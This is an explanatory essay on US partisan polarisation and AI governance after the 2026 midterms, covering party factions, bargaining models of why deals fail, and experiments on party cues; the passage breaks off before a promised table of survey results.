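# Political polarisation and AI governance: does party identity block policies that would benefit both sides?

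## The parties, the policies and the two divides

Political polarisation happens when rival parties and their supporters move further apart in what they believe, how they feel about one another, or both. AI governance is the use of laws, technical standards and oversight bodies to steer how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence. The question is whether loyalty to a party, or dislike of the other one, stops voters and lawmakers from agreeing on AI policies that would benefit both sides.

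A bill can fail for reasons other than partisan feeling. The parties may want different things, a company may lobby against it, or a faction may block its own party's proposal. All of these look like gridlock from outside, and we can only tell them apart by examining who objected and why.

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, partly because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, whose chips run most of the industry, are American companies. A two-party system is also easier to survey, because researchers have only one "other party" to ask about. In a parliament of six parties, rivals may later become coalition partners, so US findings may not apply well elsewhere. The European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with the largest centre-left and centre-right groups both in favour.

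### Four terms from the study of parties

Partisan identity is a person's sense that belonging to a party is part of who they are, which is distinct from agreeing with its policies. A woman who has called herself a Republican since childhood and takes the party's election defeats personally has a partisan identity, even if she dislikes half its platform.

Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters. Survey researchers often measure it by asking parents how they would feel if a son or daughter married someone who supports the other party. The dislike can grow even when policy views do not move apart.

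Sorting happens when people's opinions, religion and place of residence come to line up with their party. In the 1960s Congress had segregationist Democrats from the South and liberal Republicans from New York, but both types have since nearly disappeared. Sorting makes the parties more distinct even if no voter becomes more extreme, because some people switch parties without changing their opinions. Sorting has not gone far on AI. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes the technology as a rare important issue on which politicians and voters are "still making up their minds".

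Issue ownership is the public's habit of linking an issue with one party, as Americans have tended to link crime with Republicans and health care with Democrats. Democratic strategists think their party is coming to own AI regulation. Rob Flaherty co-founded Tomorrow Together, a group that spent $6.5 million in the 2026 midterms on candidates who favoured more regulation. In The Associated Press' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026), he called the issue "a jump ball" at the start of the campaign and argued that President Donald Trump's opposition to regulation had since given Democrats the lead. Flaherty has an interest in saying so, and several prominent Republicans are competing with Democrats for the issue.

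### Three families of policy

Training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to count than software. Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling, tracking or reporting those chips and the computing power they supply. Monitoring, one part of this, means that chipmakers and their customers keep track of where the hardware is and who is using it. Two of the bills in The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) are examples of compute governance. The Chip Security Act would make companies track the location of advanced processors to catch smuggling. Under the Remote Access Security Act, the Commerce Department could block Chinese companies from paying to use chips that sit in data centres outside China. Other compute rules apply to AI developers. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order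 told companies to report any training run that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, until Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

A fairness audit tests an automated decision system for unequal results or treatment. The aim is algorithmic fairness, meaning that automated decisions should not wrongly disadvantage groups of people. The work falls on the organisations that use these systems to make decisions about people, such as employers, lenders and landlords, and often on the vendors who sell them the software. Suppose a hiring tool passes 50 of every 100 men who apply and 30 of every 100 women. The women's rate is 0.6 of the men's. Under a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of disparate impact, meaning unequal results from a rule that is neutral on its face, whether or not anyone intended them. Since 2023 New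 York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor run this sort of calculation and to publish a summary. The audit does not determine whether a gap is wrongful, and much of the political argument is about that question.

Safety rules for frontier models and agents apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that the platform of Manny Rutinel, a Democrat newly elected to the House from Colorado, includes the usual demands for mandatory reports of critical safety incidents, independent reviews before major releases, and protection for whistleblowers. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with limited human supervision, also raise the question of who is responsible for what they do. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican,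 proposes to settle that through the courts. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes his plan, which would make companies liable for agents they design recklessly and users liable for agents they deploy recklessly. A lawmaker can favour one approach and distrust the other, because reporting and review are meant to catch a danger before release, while liability works mainly through the fear of having to pay afterwards.

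### Two divides that people confuse

The first divide is between Republicans and Democrats, and the second is between two groups of researchers and advocates. The AI ethics camp, whose members are often on the political left, focuses on present harms such as bias, surveillance and labour exploitation. The AI safety camp focuses on severe risks from more capable systems, including loss of human control. Proposals for fairness audits come mostly from the ethics camp, and proposals for frontier rules mostly from the safety camp. Compute monitoring appeals to safety researchers and to national-security officials who belong to neither camp.

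The ethics camp leans left, but the safety camp is not its counterpart on the right. Well before the midterms, the commentator Anton Leicht asked why David Sacks, the venture investor who was then running White House AI policy, attacked safety advocates more often than he attacked populists worried about jobs. Part of Leicht's answer was that "there are no effective altruists in the GOP, no AI safety senators". (Effective altruism is the philanthropic movement from which much of the safety camp grew.) Because safety advocates had no representation in the party, Sacks could attack them without losing support there.

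That is slightly out of date. Hawley, a Republican, now sponsors a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before deployment. This is the kind of bill the safety camp favours, and Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* describes it with some alarm.

Voters do not seem to sort their concerns about AI the way the camps do. In The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, a congressional candidate said that technology leaders were preoccupied with catastrophe, while people on the campaign trail raised children's addiction to screens, scams aimed at elderly parents and lost jobs. Yet a 73-year-old watermelon grower also brought up "rogue bots". These are one campaigner's anecdotes, but they are a reason not to assume that voters divide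 over AI the way researchers do.

### Factions inside the parties

The pro-industry right holds the White House. Trump has declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. According to *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI* (2026), a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, he has also called fears about AI safety a "hoax" and the campaign for a slowdown a "sick conspiracy" to help China. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* reports that Sacks speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". This faction wants fast AI development, new data centres and preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides or bars state laws on the same matter. According to The American Conservative, it is the smallest camp on the right but has influence out of proportion to its numbers.

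Most elected Republicans belong to a looser, generally pro-business middle. John Thune, the party's leader in the Senate, favours a "light touch" with guardrails for the gravest risks. Some in this group are moving towards regulation. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas once pushed for a federal ban on state AI regulation, but by the autumn of 2026 he was telling CNN that "we need substantially more regulation", according to The American Conservative's *Potential Vance Challengers Adopt AI Criticism Ahead Of ’28*. The article attributes the change partly to presidential ambition.

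The populist right distrusts the industry itself. *The American Covenant's Answer to AI* (Hawley, 2026) criticises those "particularly in my party" who credit American prosperity to the free market alone: "It simply is not so." Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, says Americans will not be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Amy Kremer, who founded Women for Trump, told a crowd protesting against a data centre in West Virginia, "I'm not a sheep, I don't just blindly follow." Few people have a stronger partisan identity than Kremer, yet it has not made her follow the president on this issue. She is an activist, though, and activists are not typical voters.

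China hawks care most about keeping advanced chips away from the Chinese military, and they will criticise their own administration over it. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, calls the best American chips "crown jewels". In the Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI* (2026), he asked why the Commerce Department had "so adamantly opposed" export controls. Democrats share the concern. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren co-sponsor the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more power over chip exports, and issued a joint statement supporting it in November.

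Progressive Democrats want to ban some kinds of AI. "We ban AI systems that are too powerful for humans to control," Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, told a Washington conference in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wants a moratorium on new data centres and a one-time 50 per cent tax on the leading AI firms, to be paid into a public wealth fund.

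Business-friendly Democrats want rules that the industry can accept. Representative Zoe Lofgren of California promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation" in AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote a frontier-safety bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte, takes a position between the two wings. At the September conference she asked for "a long sequence of small correct decisions".

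Critics on the left attribute the business-friendly wing's positions to its donors. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* reports that all five members of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Lofgren, drew outsized support from AI-linked donors and political committees. The donations are real, but they do not show that money changed anyone's position. In October Lofgren and other senior Democrats wrote to five AI companies, asking them to report cases in which their systems had taken unintended actions. Whatever its cause, the split has consequences. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a leading House Democrat undercutting a bipartisan draft in June. That episode is evidence of disunity among Democrats, not of hostility between the parties.

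Populists on the left and right have tried to join forces. Party labels did not stop Sanders and Bannon from speaking back to back at the September conference, but The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* describes their disagreement about China. Sanders urged Trump to strike a deal with China's president, Xi Jinping, to slow AI development. Bannon wanted Chinese students out of American technology courses and Chinese-owned companies out of the country.

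### Congress after the 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. A recount in Minnesota gave them their 260th House seat on December 3. No party has won a larger House majority since 1990, according to Lee (2026) in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*. Two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on December 12. Republicans are the favourites in both, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*, and winning them would make the final House count 260 to 175. The new Congress opens on January 3, 2027, and Hakeem Jeffries of New York is in line to be Speaker.

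| | House (435 seats) | Senate (100 seats) |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, including allied independents | 260 | 56 |
| Republicans | 173, with two seats open | 44 |
| Votes to pass an ordinary bill | 218 | 51, after 60 to end debate |
| Votes to override a veto | 290 | 67 |

According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Democrats also took six governorships from Republicans, bringing their total to 30.

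The Democratic majority is large, but it cannot legislate alone. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. If every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, overriding a veto would take 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Even a bill Trump was willing to sign would usually need four Republican senators to end debate. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore rates two kinds of measure as the most likely to pass: those with support in both parties, such as children's online safety and chip export controls, and provisions attached to bills Congress must pass. One of those bills, the annual defence bill, is already moving through Congress, and both Jeffries and the outgoing Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, want to add limits on chip sales to China.

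## How party identity could block a deal that helps both sides

Lawmakers sometimes vote against a bill that they prefer to current law. Standard theories of legislative voting rule this out, because they assume that each lawmaker votes for the bill or current law, whichever is closer to their ideal policy. Under these theories, a state legislator who wants a gas tax of 40 cents a gallon, in a state that charges 22, should vote for 31. In *Legislative Holdouts*, Anderson, Butler and Harbridge (2014) asked about 270 state legislators how they would vote on a gas tax exactly halfway between their state's current tax and the one they wanted, and 28 per cent said they would vote against it.

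Only about one in twenty of the legislators they contacted replied, and the vote was hypothetical, so the figure is rough. The same three political scientists, Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong, later surveyed state legislators and city officials. *Rejecting Compromise* reports that 13 to 23 per cent of them turn down such "half-loaf" offers.

Even a share that small can defeat a bill. Suppose 60 members of a 100-seat legislature would benefit from a bill. If a fifth of them hold out, the bill gets 48 votes and fails. At that rate, a bill would have to benefit 75 senators to reach the 60 votes it usually needs in the US Senate.

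There are four main accounts of how party feeling or party competition could lead to such a vote.

### Resenting the other side's gain

An anti-trade preference is a willingness to refuse a deal that benefits one's own side because the other side would also gain. Here the trade is a political bargain, though most of the research concerns trade between countries. The motive may be spite, meaning pleasure in a rival's loss, or rivalry for status, in which a person wishes the rival no harm but cares who comes out ahead. *Identity Politics and Trade Policy*, by Grossman and Helpman, presents an economic model in which a person's well-being depends on what she consumes and on her pride in the standing of the groups she identifies with.

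BFI's *Jealousy of Trade* (2025), a brief on work by the economists Alex Imas, Kristóf Madarász and Heather Sarsons, describes a third motive, which is that some people get value from having things that others want and lack. People with this preference were no keener on a tariff than anyone else once the researchers told them it would not harm the foreign country.

Mutz and Kim (2017), in *Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, found that a strong sense of competition between groups led some Americans to prefer policies that helped their own country and hurt the partner over policies that helped both. Applying this finding to parties requires an inference, but Democrats and Republicans compete in elections, so the same sense of competition plausibly exists between them. The willingness to hurt the other side does seem to have a limit. Yeung and Quek, in *Relative Gains in the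 Shadow of a Trade War*, found that people wanted to gain more than the partner when both were gaining, but that this concern was offset when the partner was losing, which suggests a wish to stay ahead more than a wish to do harm.

### Distrusting the other side's offer

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of an offer because an opponent made it. In *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, Ross (1995) treats it as a barrier to settling disputes. Maoz, Ward and colleagues found in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (2002) that Israeli Jews rated an Israeli peace plan lower when researchers attributed it to the Palestinians.

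A lawmaker with an anti-trade preference dislikes what the rival would get, while one subject to reactive devaluation undervalues what her own side would get because the rival proposed it. The second lawmaker might accept the same text from a colleague or a neutral commission. Some of this discounting is sensible, since opponents rarely make concessions without getting something in return, and a member with no time to read a long bill on AI training thresholds may reasonably treat the sponsor's party as a clue to its contents. It becomes an error when she has read the text and still values it less because of who proposed it.

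Among the state legislators in the gas-tax survey, the party of the bill's sponsors made no detectable difference to how many held out. Legislators expected their own party to get less credit for a bill sponsored by the other party, but that expectation did not make them more likely to vote no.

### Fearing one's own voters

Fear of retribution from voters did matter in that survey. Legislators who expected heavy retribution for compromising were 22 percentage points more likely to hold out than those who expected none. In further interviews, legislators mostly feared retribution from primary voters, who choose a party's candidate before the general election, and not from donors or the wider electorate (Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong, 2020, *Primary Voters as the Source of Punishment*).

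Most voters, including most primary voters, reward a legislator for compromising. The exceptions are voters of the legislator's own party who oppose the particular compromise, and they made up roughly a third of the primary voters whom Anderson and colleagues surveyed. A legislator may still be wise to fear them, because they are more likely than others to follow the issue and to be active in politics. Each compromise may also anger a different third of primary voters, and a challenger can campaign on just one of the legislator's votes.

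This mechanism can work even if the lawmaker does not dislike the other party. The voters who punish the lawmaker object to the substance of the deal, so their anger is not purely a matter of party loyalty.

The book's main cautionary tale is about the San Rafael Swell, a stretch of canyon country in Utah. In 2000 Chris Cannon, a conservative Republican, introduced a bill to make it a national conservation area. The bill would have ended oil and gas leasing there and closed some off-road vehicle trails. President Bill Clinton's interior secretary and the county's commissioners had agreed to the plan. Some environmental groups opposed it because it stopped short of full wilderness protection, and their allies in the House pushed amendments to strengthen it. Cannon withdrew the bill after one of these amendments passed, banning off-road vehicles from areas under study as wilderness.

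Anderson and colleagues conclude that the failure left everyone worse off. The outcome was a little less clear-cut, because in 2019 Congress granted the wilderness protection the holdouts had wanted. But for almost twenty years before that, the land had far weaker protection than Cannon's bill offered.

### Waiting for a better majority

In *Insecure Majorities*, the political scientist Frances Lee traces much of the conflict in Congress to close competition for control of it. For decades after 1932, Democrats seemed to have a permanent hold on Congress, so Republicans who wanted to influence a law had to bargain. In 1980, Republicans unexpectedly won the Senate. Since then, she argues, either party could have won control in most elections, and each has worked to make the other look bad.

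Lee told Andy Fitch in *Partisan Conflict Separate from the Policy* how a minority party reasons: "Why compromise now if my party might win back power after the next election". Cooperation also weakens a minority's case to voters, who have less reason to change the majority if the two parties wrote the budget together. In a summary of her book, Lee describes junior Republicans forcing votes on across-the-board spending cuts to show how the parties differed, while senior Republicans on the committee that writes spending bills pleaded with them to stop.

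This can happen even when the parties don't hate each other or disagree about policy. Waiting may help explain the delay over the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on AI safety. Dominance by one party can also cause trouble, because the dominant party tends to split into factions, as Lee concedes the Democrats did between the late 1930s and the 1970s.

### A worked example

A small bargaining model shows how these pressures combine. Suppose a deal gives party A a gain of 3 and party B a gain of 2, while no deal gives both 0. Each party also resents the other's gain and subtracts *w* times that gain from its own, where *w* is the strength of the anti-trade preference. When *w* is 0, a party ignores its rival's gain, and when *w* is 1, it minds each unit of that gain as much as it enjoys a unit of its own.

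A's value is then 3 − 2*w*, and B's is 2 − 3*w*. B refuses once *w* exceeds 2/3, although A would accept until *w* reached 1.5. If A makes a side payment of 0.5 to B, each side gains 2.5 and values the deal at 2.5(1 − *w*), so both accept until *w* reaches 1.

| Weight on the rival's gain (*w*) | A's value, original deal | B's value, original deal | Each side's value, even split |
|---|---|---|---|
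| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | −1.6 | −0.5 |

A deal fails once *w* exceeds the smaller gain divided by the larger one, so lopsided deals are more fragile. Gains of 4 and 1 also add up to 5, but that deal fails once *w* passes 1/4. Doubling both gains does not help, since the ratio stays the same. Side payments cannot save the deal once *w* is above 1. However the two sides divide the gain, the values they place on the deal add up to 5(1 − *w*), which is then negative, so at least one side is worse off.

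Now suppose that signing any deal also carries a fixed electoral penalty of 1 for each side, representing the risk of a primary challenge. B now accepts the original deal only if *w* is 1/3 or less, and the even split only if *w* is 0.6 or less. If the penalty were above 2, B would refuse the original deal even with no resentment. A larger deal makes the penalty easier to overcome. If both gains double to 6 and 4 while the penalty stays at 1, the highest *w* at which B accepts rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Negotiators can therefore address legislators' electoral fears by enlarging a deal as well as balancing it, but to overcome resentment they need to balance it.

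Finally, suppose B can wait for the next election. If it wins, it passes its own version, worth 4 to B and 1 to A, and if it loses, it gets nothing. Without resentment or the electoral cost, B prefers waiting to the original deal if its chance of winning is above 50 per cent, and to the even split only if the chance is above 62.5 per cent. Resentment makes waiting much more attractive. With *w* at 0.4, the original deal is worth only 0.8 to B and its own version 3.6, so B will wait if its chance of winning is above about 22 per cent.

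A party that rejects a compromise in the hope of dictating terms after it wins is probably overestimating what it will get. In *Congress as Problem Solver*, Curry and Lee (2026) traced 312 priorities of congressional majorities from 1985 to 2024, of which 152 led to a new law. Majorities passed only 14 per cent of those laws without significant concessions to the minority.

The model also crudely assumes that *w* is fixed and the same for both parties, and that they agree on what the deal gives each of them. In a dispute about AI, they may well disagree about that, because nobody knows how dangerous the next system will be.

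### Package deals and broken promises

Legislators usually compensate each other with provisions rather than money. Suppose A accepts a clause that lowers its gain by 0.25 and raises B's by 0.75. Each side then gains 2.75, more than under the even split, because the clause helps B more than it hurts A.

Policies that would fail separately can pass as a package in which each side accepts something it cares little about in return for something it cares about more. Say policy X is worth 4 to A and costs B 1, while policy Y is worth 4 to B and costs A 1. Each fails alone, even if *w* is 0. Together they give each side 3, and both accept as long as *w* is below 1. The draft paper *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc, 2025) makes the same point about moral convictions, arguing that Democrats and Republicans can both gain by exchanging commitments because they hold different beliefs.

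In March 2020, Congress passed a $2.2 trillion pandemic relief law that combined both parties' priorities. Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Republican leader, had proposed about $1 trillion of relief built around business aid, cash payments, industry loans and health care. Democrats wanted a weekly unemployment bonus, a pause on student loan payments and more money for hospitals and states. By December the parties were stuck again, with Democrats asking for state aid and Republicans for a shield against lawsuits, and they settled by dropping both demands. Deals that combine both parties' priorities are uncommon. According to Curry and Lee, only 8 per cent of the majority's successes came from trading one party's priorities for the other's. In more than half, the majority backed down on its contentious proposals.

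Packages may be rare partly because they depend on promises. Suppose Congress passes X first, on the understanding that Y will follow. When Y comes up, A already has its 4, and keeping its word would lower its payoff by 1 plus *w* times the 4 that B would gain. With *w* at 0.5, that is a loss of 3 instead of 1. Resentment therefore makes cheating more attractive, and B, expecting to be cheated, refuses to vote for X.

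Putting both policies in one bill solves the problem of timing, but the law still depends on what later officials do. Agencies must write rules, Congress must provide money, and a new majority may repeal one half and keep the other. Democrats created clean-energy tax credits in 2022 without Republican votes, and in 2025 Republicans moved to phase many of them out, after businesses had invested billions of dollars relying on them. A deal that traded federal AI safety rules for preemption of state laws would face a similar risk if the state laws lost force immediately while a federal agency still had to write the safety rules. Negotiators can reduce the risk by having both halves take effect together, or by making each lapse if the other does.

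### Other reasons for deadlock

Sometimes one side would lose from a deal. If A would gain 3 and B would lose 1, party identity isn't needed to explain why B refuses. For example, a lawmaker who believes that unequal results are often fair will see it as a loss if companies must audit their hiring software for disparate impact, whichever party proposed the rule.

Outsiders can easily mistake a conflict of this kind for stubbornness. In 2011 Republican politicians said they would reject a budget with $10 of spending cuts for every $1 of tax increases. Anderson, Butler and Harbridge point out that these Republicans may simply have cared more about taxes than about spending. The researchers chose the gas tax to avoid this ambiguity, because it is a single number and a legislator's preferred level is easy to identify.

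Lobbying could also block a deal. A company that stands to lose heavily from a rule will usually spend more to stop it than millions of people who each gain a little will spend to pass it. The company can have allies in both parties, so the resulting deadlock need not follow party lines.

A bill can also fail because it is a low priority. Even the policies that congressional leaders announce at the start of a session fail about half the time, by Curry and Lee's count. A bill that no leader cares about can fail without anyone opposing it, so its failure is weak evidence that party identity blocked it.

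Committees and chambers also fight over who gets to write a law. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, members of both parties agreed that Congress should repair the 1887 law on counting electoral votes. A bipartisan group of senators produced a draft, but members of the House committee investigating the attack criticised it. Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat on that committee, called the draft "not remotely sufficient" but declined to say why. Curry and Lee suspect that the House members mainly thought they should be in charge. Democrats controlled both chambers at the time, so hostility between the parties cannot explain that part of the delay.

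Besides the veto and the Senate's 60-vote rule, Curry and Lee's *Non-Party Government* points to two chambers elected in different ways and leaders who struggle to unite members from very different districts.

### What each explanation predicts

A single failed vote is usually consistent with several of these explanations. They are easier to tell apart when something changes, for example when the same text gets a new sponsor, a concession meets a stated objection, or control of Congress shifts.

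| Explanation | What we should observe if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-trade preference | Support falls as the other party's gain grows, even if one's own gain stays the same; balancing the deal wins votes | Support depends only on one's own gain |
| Reactive devaluation | Support for identical text changes with the party of its sponsor | Both parties judge the text alike whoever offers it |
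| Fear of primary voters | Lawmakers accept in private what they reject in public; members who are retiring are readier to sign | Retiring members vote like those facing a primary |
| Competition for control | The party that expects to gain power stalls; positions flip when control changes | Positions stay the same after control changes |
| Real conflict of interests or values | Opponents object to particular clauses, and changing those clauses wins votes | Opponents still refuse after getting the changes they asked for |
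| Lobbying | Opponents come from both parties, and amendments match what the affected companies asked for | The bill fails with no organised opposition |
| Low priority | No hearing, no vote and little public opposition; the bill passes easily once attached to a larger one | Leaders give the bill time and still lose |
| Quarrels over jurisdiction | Rival bills on the same subject come from the same party; agreement on who leads ends the delay | One committee is clearly in charge and the bill still fails |

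Industry opposition can work through party loyalty. An industry group that wants to block a bill may pay for a primary challenger, or for advertisements accusing a member of selling out to the other party. If the member then votes against the bill, the vote will look like party loyalty, and the member may even describe it that way, although the opposition began with industry. So when an objection was raised, and who raised it first, can be better evidence of its cause than the final vote count.

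## Experiments on party cues, spite and compromise

One way researchers separate these explanations is to show everyone the same proposal but randomly vary which party appears to support it. Because the versions are assigned at random, a reliable gap in support between the groups comes from the party cue, meaning the information about which party or leader backs a policy.

### The same bill under a different label

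In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 2003 as *Party Over Policy*, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked American undergraduates to judge one of two welfare plans. The generous plan paid a family with one child about $800 a month and added food stamps, housing subsidies and job training. The harsh plan paid $250 a month and cut families off for life after 18 months. Without party labels, liberal students preferred the generous plan and conservative students the harsh one. With labels, students on both sides supported whichever plan their own party backed, almost regardless of its content. Yet they said the plan's details had influenced them more than their party's view.

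Cohen's samples were small, and students are not typical voters. In January 2017 the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope surveyed about 1,300 people nationwide. Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues at different times, so they could truthfully attribute either to him. Republicans who heard that Trump backed the liberal side of an issue became about 15 percentage points more likely to back it too. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics both moved a lot. Trump was taking office that month and had an unusual hold on his party, so a cue from an ordinary committee chair would probably have less effect.

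A 15-point shift can have different causes. A Republican may follow Trump because she trusts his judgement or because disagreeing with him would feel disloyal. In *Affect or Ideology?*, Fuller, de la Cerda and Rametta (2023) tried to distinguish these motives by measuring how each person felt about the two parties before showing them any bills. In autumn 2022 they asked 3,098 Americans about a $12 minimum wage, a 20 per cent rise in the border-protection budget and larger farm subsidies. They randomly named a Democratic, Republican or nonpartisan group as the sponsor, so a Democrat might read about a Republican plan to raise the minimum wage.

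Sponsorship by the other party generally moved people more than sponsorship by their own. The strongest reactions against the other party's bills came from people who liked their own party far more than the other one, and how far left or right they stood mattered much less. This is fairly direct evidence that affective polarisation makes people devalue an opponent's offer. However, Fuller and colleagues randomised which party sponsored a bill, not how much people disliked the other party. People who dislike the other party also tend to differ in other ways, such as the news they watch, and one of those differences could explain their reactions. The paper is also an early draft.

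### Opposition counts for more than endorsement

Few voters can tell how a particular trade agreement or AI rule would affect them. In *Uncertain Signals*, Ma and Miles (2025) used a volunteer survey panel at Harvard to test party cues on a hypothetical trade agreement between the United States and the United Kingdom. All 964 participants read that the deal was awaiting a vote in Congress. One in seven read nothing more, and the rest also read that most Democrats in Congress, most Republicans in Congress or most members of both parties supported or opposed it.

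Support fell by 22 percentage points when a participant's own party opposed the agreement, by 15 when both parties opposed it and by 10 when the other party supported it. Support did not rise when a participant's own party supported the agreement, when both parties did, or when the other party opposed it. About 80 per cent of participants already supported the agreement to some degree, which left little room for a rise. But fewer believed that it would benefit them or their community, and favourable cues did not raise those figures either.

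Ma and Miles suspect that a party's opposition to a policy frightens people when they cannot work out who will lose. Their second survey asked 974 people about a trade agreement with Japan, a tax cut for households earning under $100,000 and a bill to drop work permits for 14- and 15-year-olds. Party cues moved opinion only on trade. They reason that people know whether they earn less than $100,000, so they do not need a party to tell them whether a tax cut will help them. In the first survey, participants who received a discouraging cue from one party were also about 10 points more likely to click on further reading, as worried people might. The explanation is plausible, but every participant answered the trade question first, and both samples were volunteers.

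If Ma and Miles are right, AI rules fall into the same category as trade. Most voters do not know whether an audit of hiring software would help or hurt them, so they would have reason to worry if their party opposed it. Joint sponsorship would then win few new supporters, but it would help by preventing this discouraging cue. Reactive devaluation also predicts the 10-point drop. Participants learned who supported the deal but not who would gain from it, so the drop isn't evidence of an anti-trade preference.

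### Warnings about China

Compute rules are partly foreign policy. Guisinger and Saunders (2016) point out in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* that international issues are "distant from most voters' everyday concerns", which leaves leaders more room to shape opinion. In 2019, the political scientist Rachel Myrick tested this on China by giving participants a summary of an intelligence assessment attributed either to nonpartisan experts or to the Trump administration. She found some evidence that attributing it to the administration pushed Democrats and Republicans further apart. In 2021, she warned that politicians who play up foreign threats could deepen the divide.

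Another team repeated the experiment in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans, and added a version of the warnings from the Biden administration. The warnings covered China's military build-up, its theft of information and its subsidies to its own firms. A control group read nothing. The researchers then asked participants about four policies: higher military spending, limits on scientific exchange, less trade with China and financial support for strategic American companies.

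Support for the tougher policies rose in both parties, whoever gave the warning. None of the 24 estimates was negative, so there was no sign that Democrats became less hawkish after hearing from Trump, or Republicans after hearing from Biden. Biden's warning narrowed one partisan gap, on scientific exchange, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Trump's warning may have widened the gap on military spending, but the effect did not meet the team's threshold for statistical significance.

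The team's explanation is that the parties had come to agree about China between 2019 and 2023, so a warning no longer made people think of party. Participants felt no warmer towards the other party on any of four measures. Voters can therefore come to agree on a policy while disliking each other as much as before. This is encouraging for chip controls, but participants read a warning, not a bill, and someone who accepts Trump's account of the threat may still resist the policy he prefers. Results were more mixed in two experiments on Taiwan, where some policies became partisan once researchers presented Taiwan as one party's cause and others stayed bipartisan.

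### Refusing to gain, and paying to stop a rival gaining

The sponsor's party made no difference in the gas-tax survey of state legislators, so the survey is evidence of resistance to compromise, not of party feeling. Among voters, Americans tell pollsters that they want the parties to work together. But in experiments that Laurel Harbridge, Neil Malhotra and Brian Harrison published in 2014, people who read about particular laws rated one that their own party had passed largely alone about as highly as one that both parties had backed.

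That fits with the finding that most voters reward a legislator for compromising, because voters in the two studies had different alternatives to compromise. Voters prefer a compromise to no law at all, but not to an outright win. A lawmaker who expects an outright win can therefore refuse to deal without disappointing many supporters.

Rachel Gershon and Ariel Fridman looked at spite more directly in *Individuals Prefer to Harm Their Own Group Rather Than Help an Opposing Group* (2022). In six studies on parties, abortion and guns, they made people choose between taking money from an organisation on their own side and giving money to one on the other side. Most took money from their own side. When the money was real, people preferred to take more than three times as much from their own side as they would otherwise have had to give the other. They did this even though they thought their own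 side would spend the money better.

In the bargaining model, giving up 3 to deny a rival 1 means that *w*, the weight on the rival's gain, is above 3, far past the level at which every deal fails. Congress passes bills that benefit both parties every year, which would be impossible if those choices carried over to legislation. The likeliest reason for the difference is the one participants gave, that helping the opposing group went against their values. They objected to giving the money themselves, which is closer to the model's fixed penalty for signing a deal than to *w* and need not grow with the rival's gain. A bill that helps both sides also offers a gain, whereas Gershon and Fridman let people choose only between losses.

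Deliberate harm seems to be less common. In five studies for *The Limits of Partisan Prejudice* (2017), Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood found that people who strongly disliked the other party avoided its supporters and wanted favours for their own side, but were no more willing to harm opponents on purpose than people with milder feelings. This is less reassuring for legislation than for everyday life, because lawmakers can block a bill without wishing anyone harm, just by withholding their votes.

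### Political messages about AI

According to *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of state legislators, AI policy began with broad support in both parties and without established party cues. Experiments from 2024 therefore measured public opinion before most voters knew where their party stood. The largest of these, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the weeks before the US presidential election.

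The experiment randomly assigned each participant to a control group or to one of three statements by a fictitious politician about automation and AI. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology. In the pessimistic one, he predicted fewer and worse jobs, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, he called the future uncertain and promised some support for the technology and some protection for workers. Participants had to answer questions about what they had read correctly before they could continue. They then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements.

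In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition. The table gives the change from that group in percentage points.

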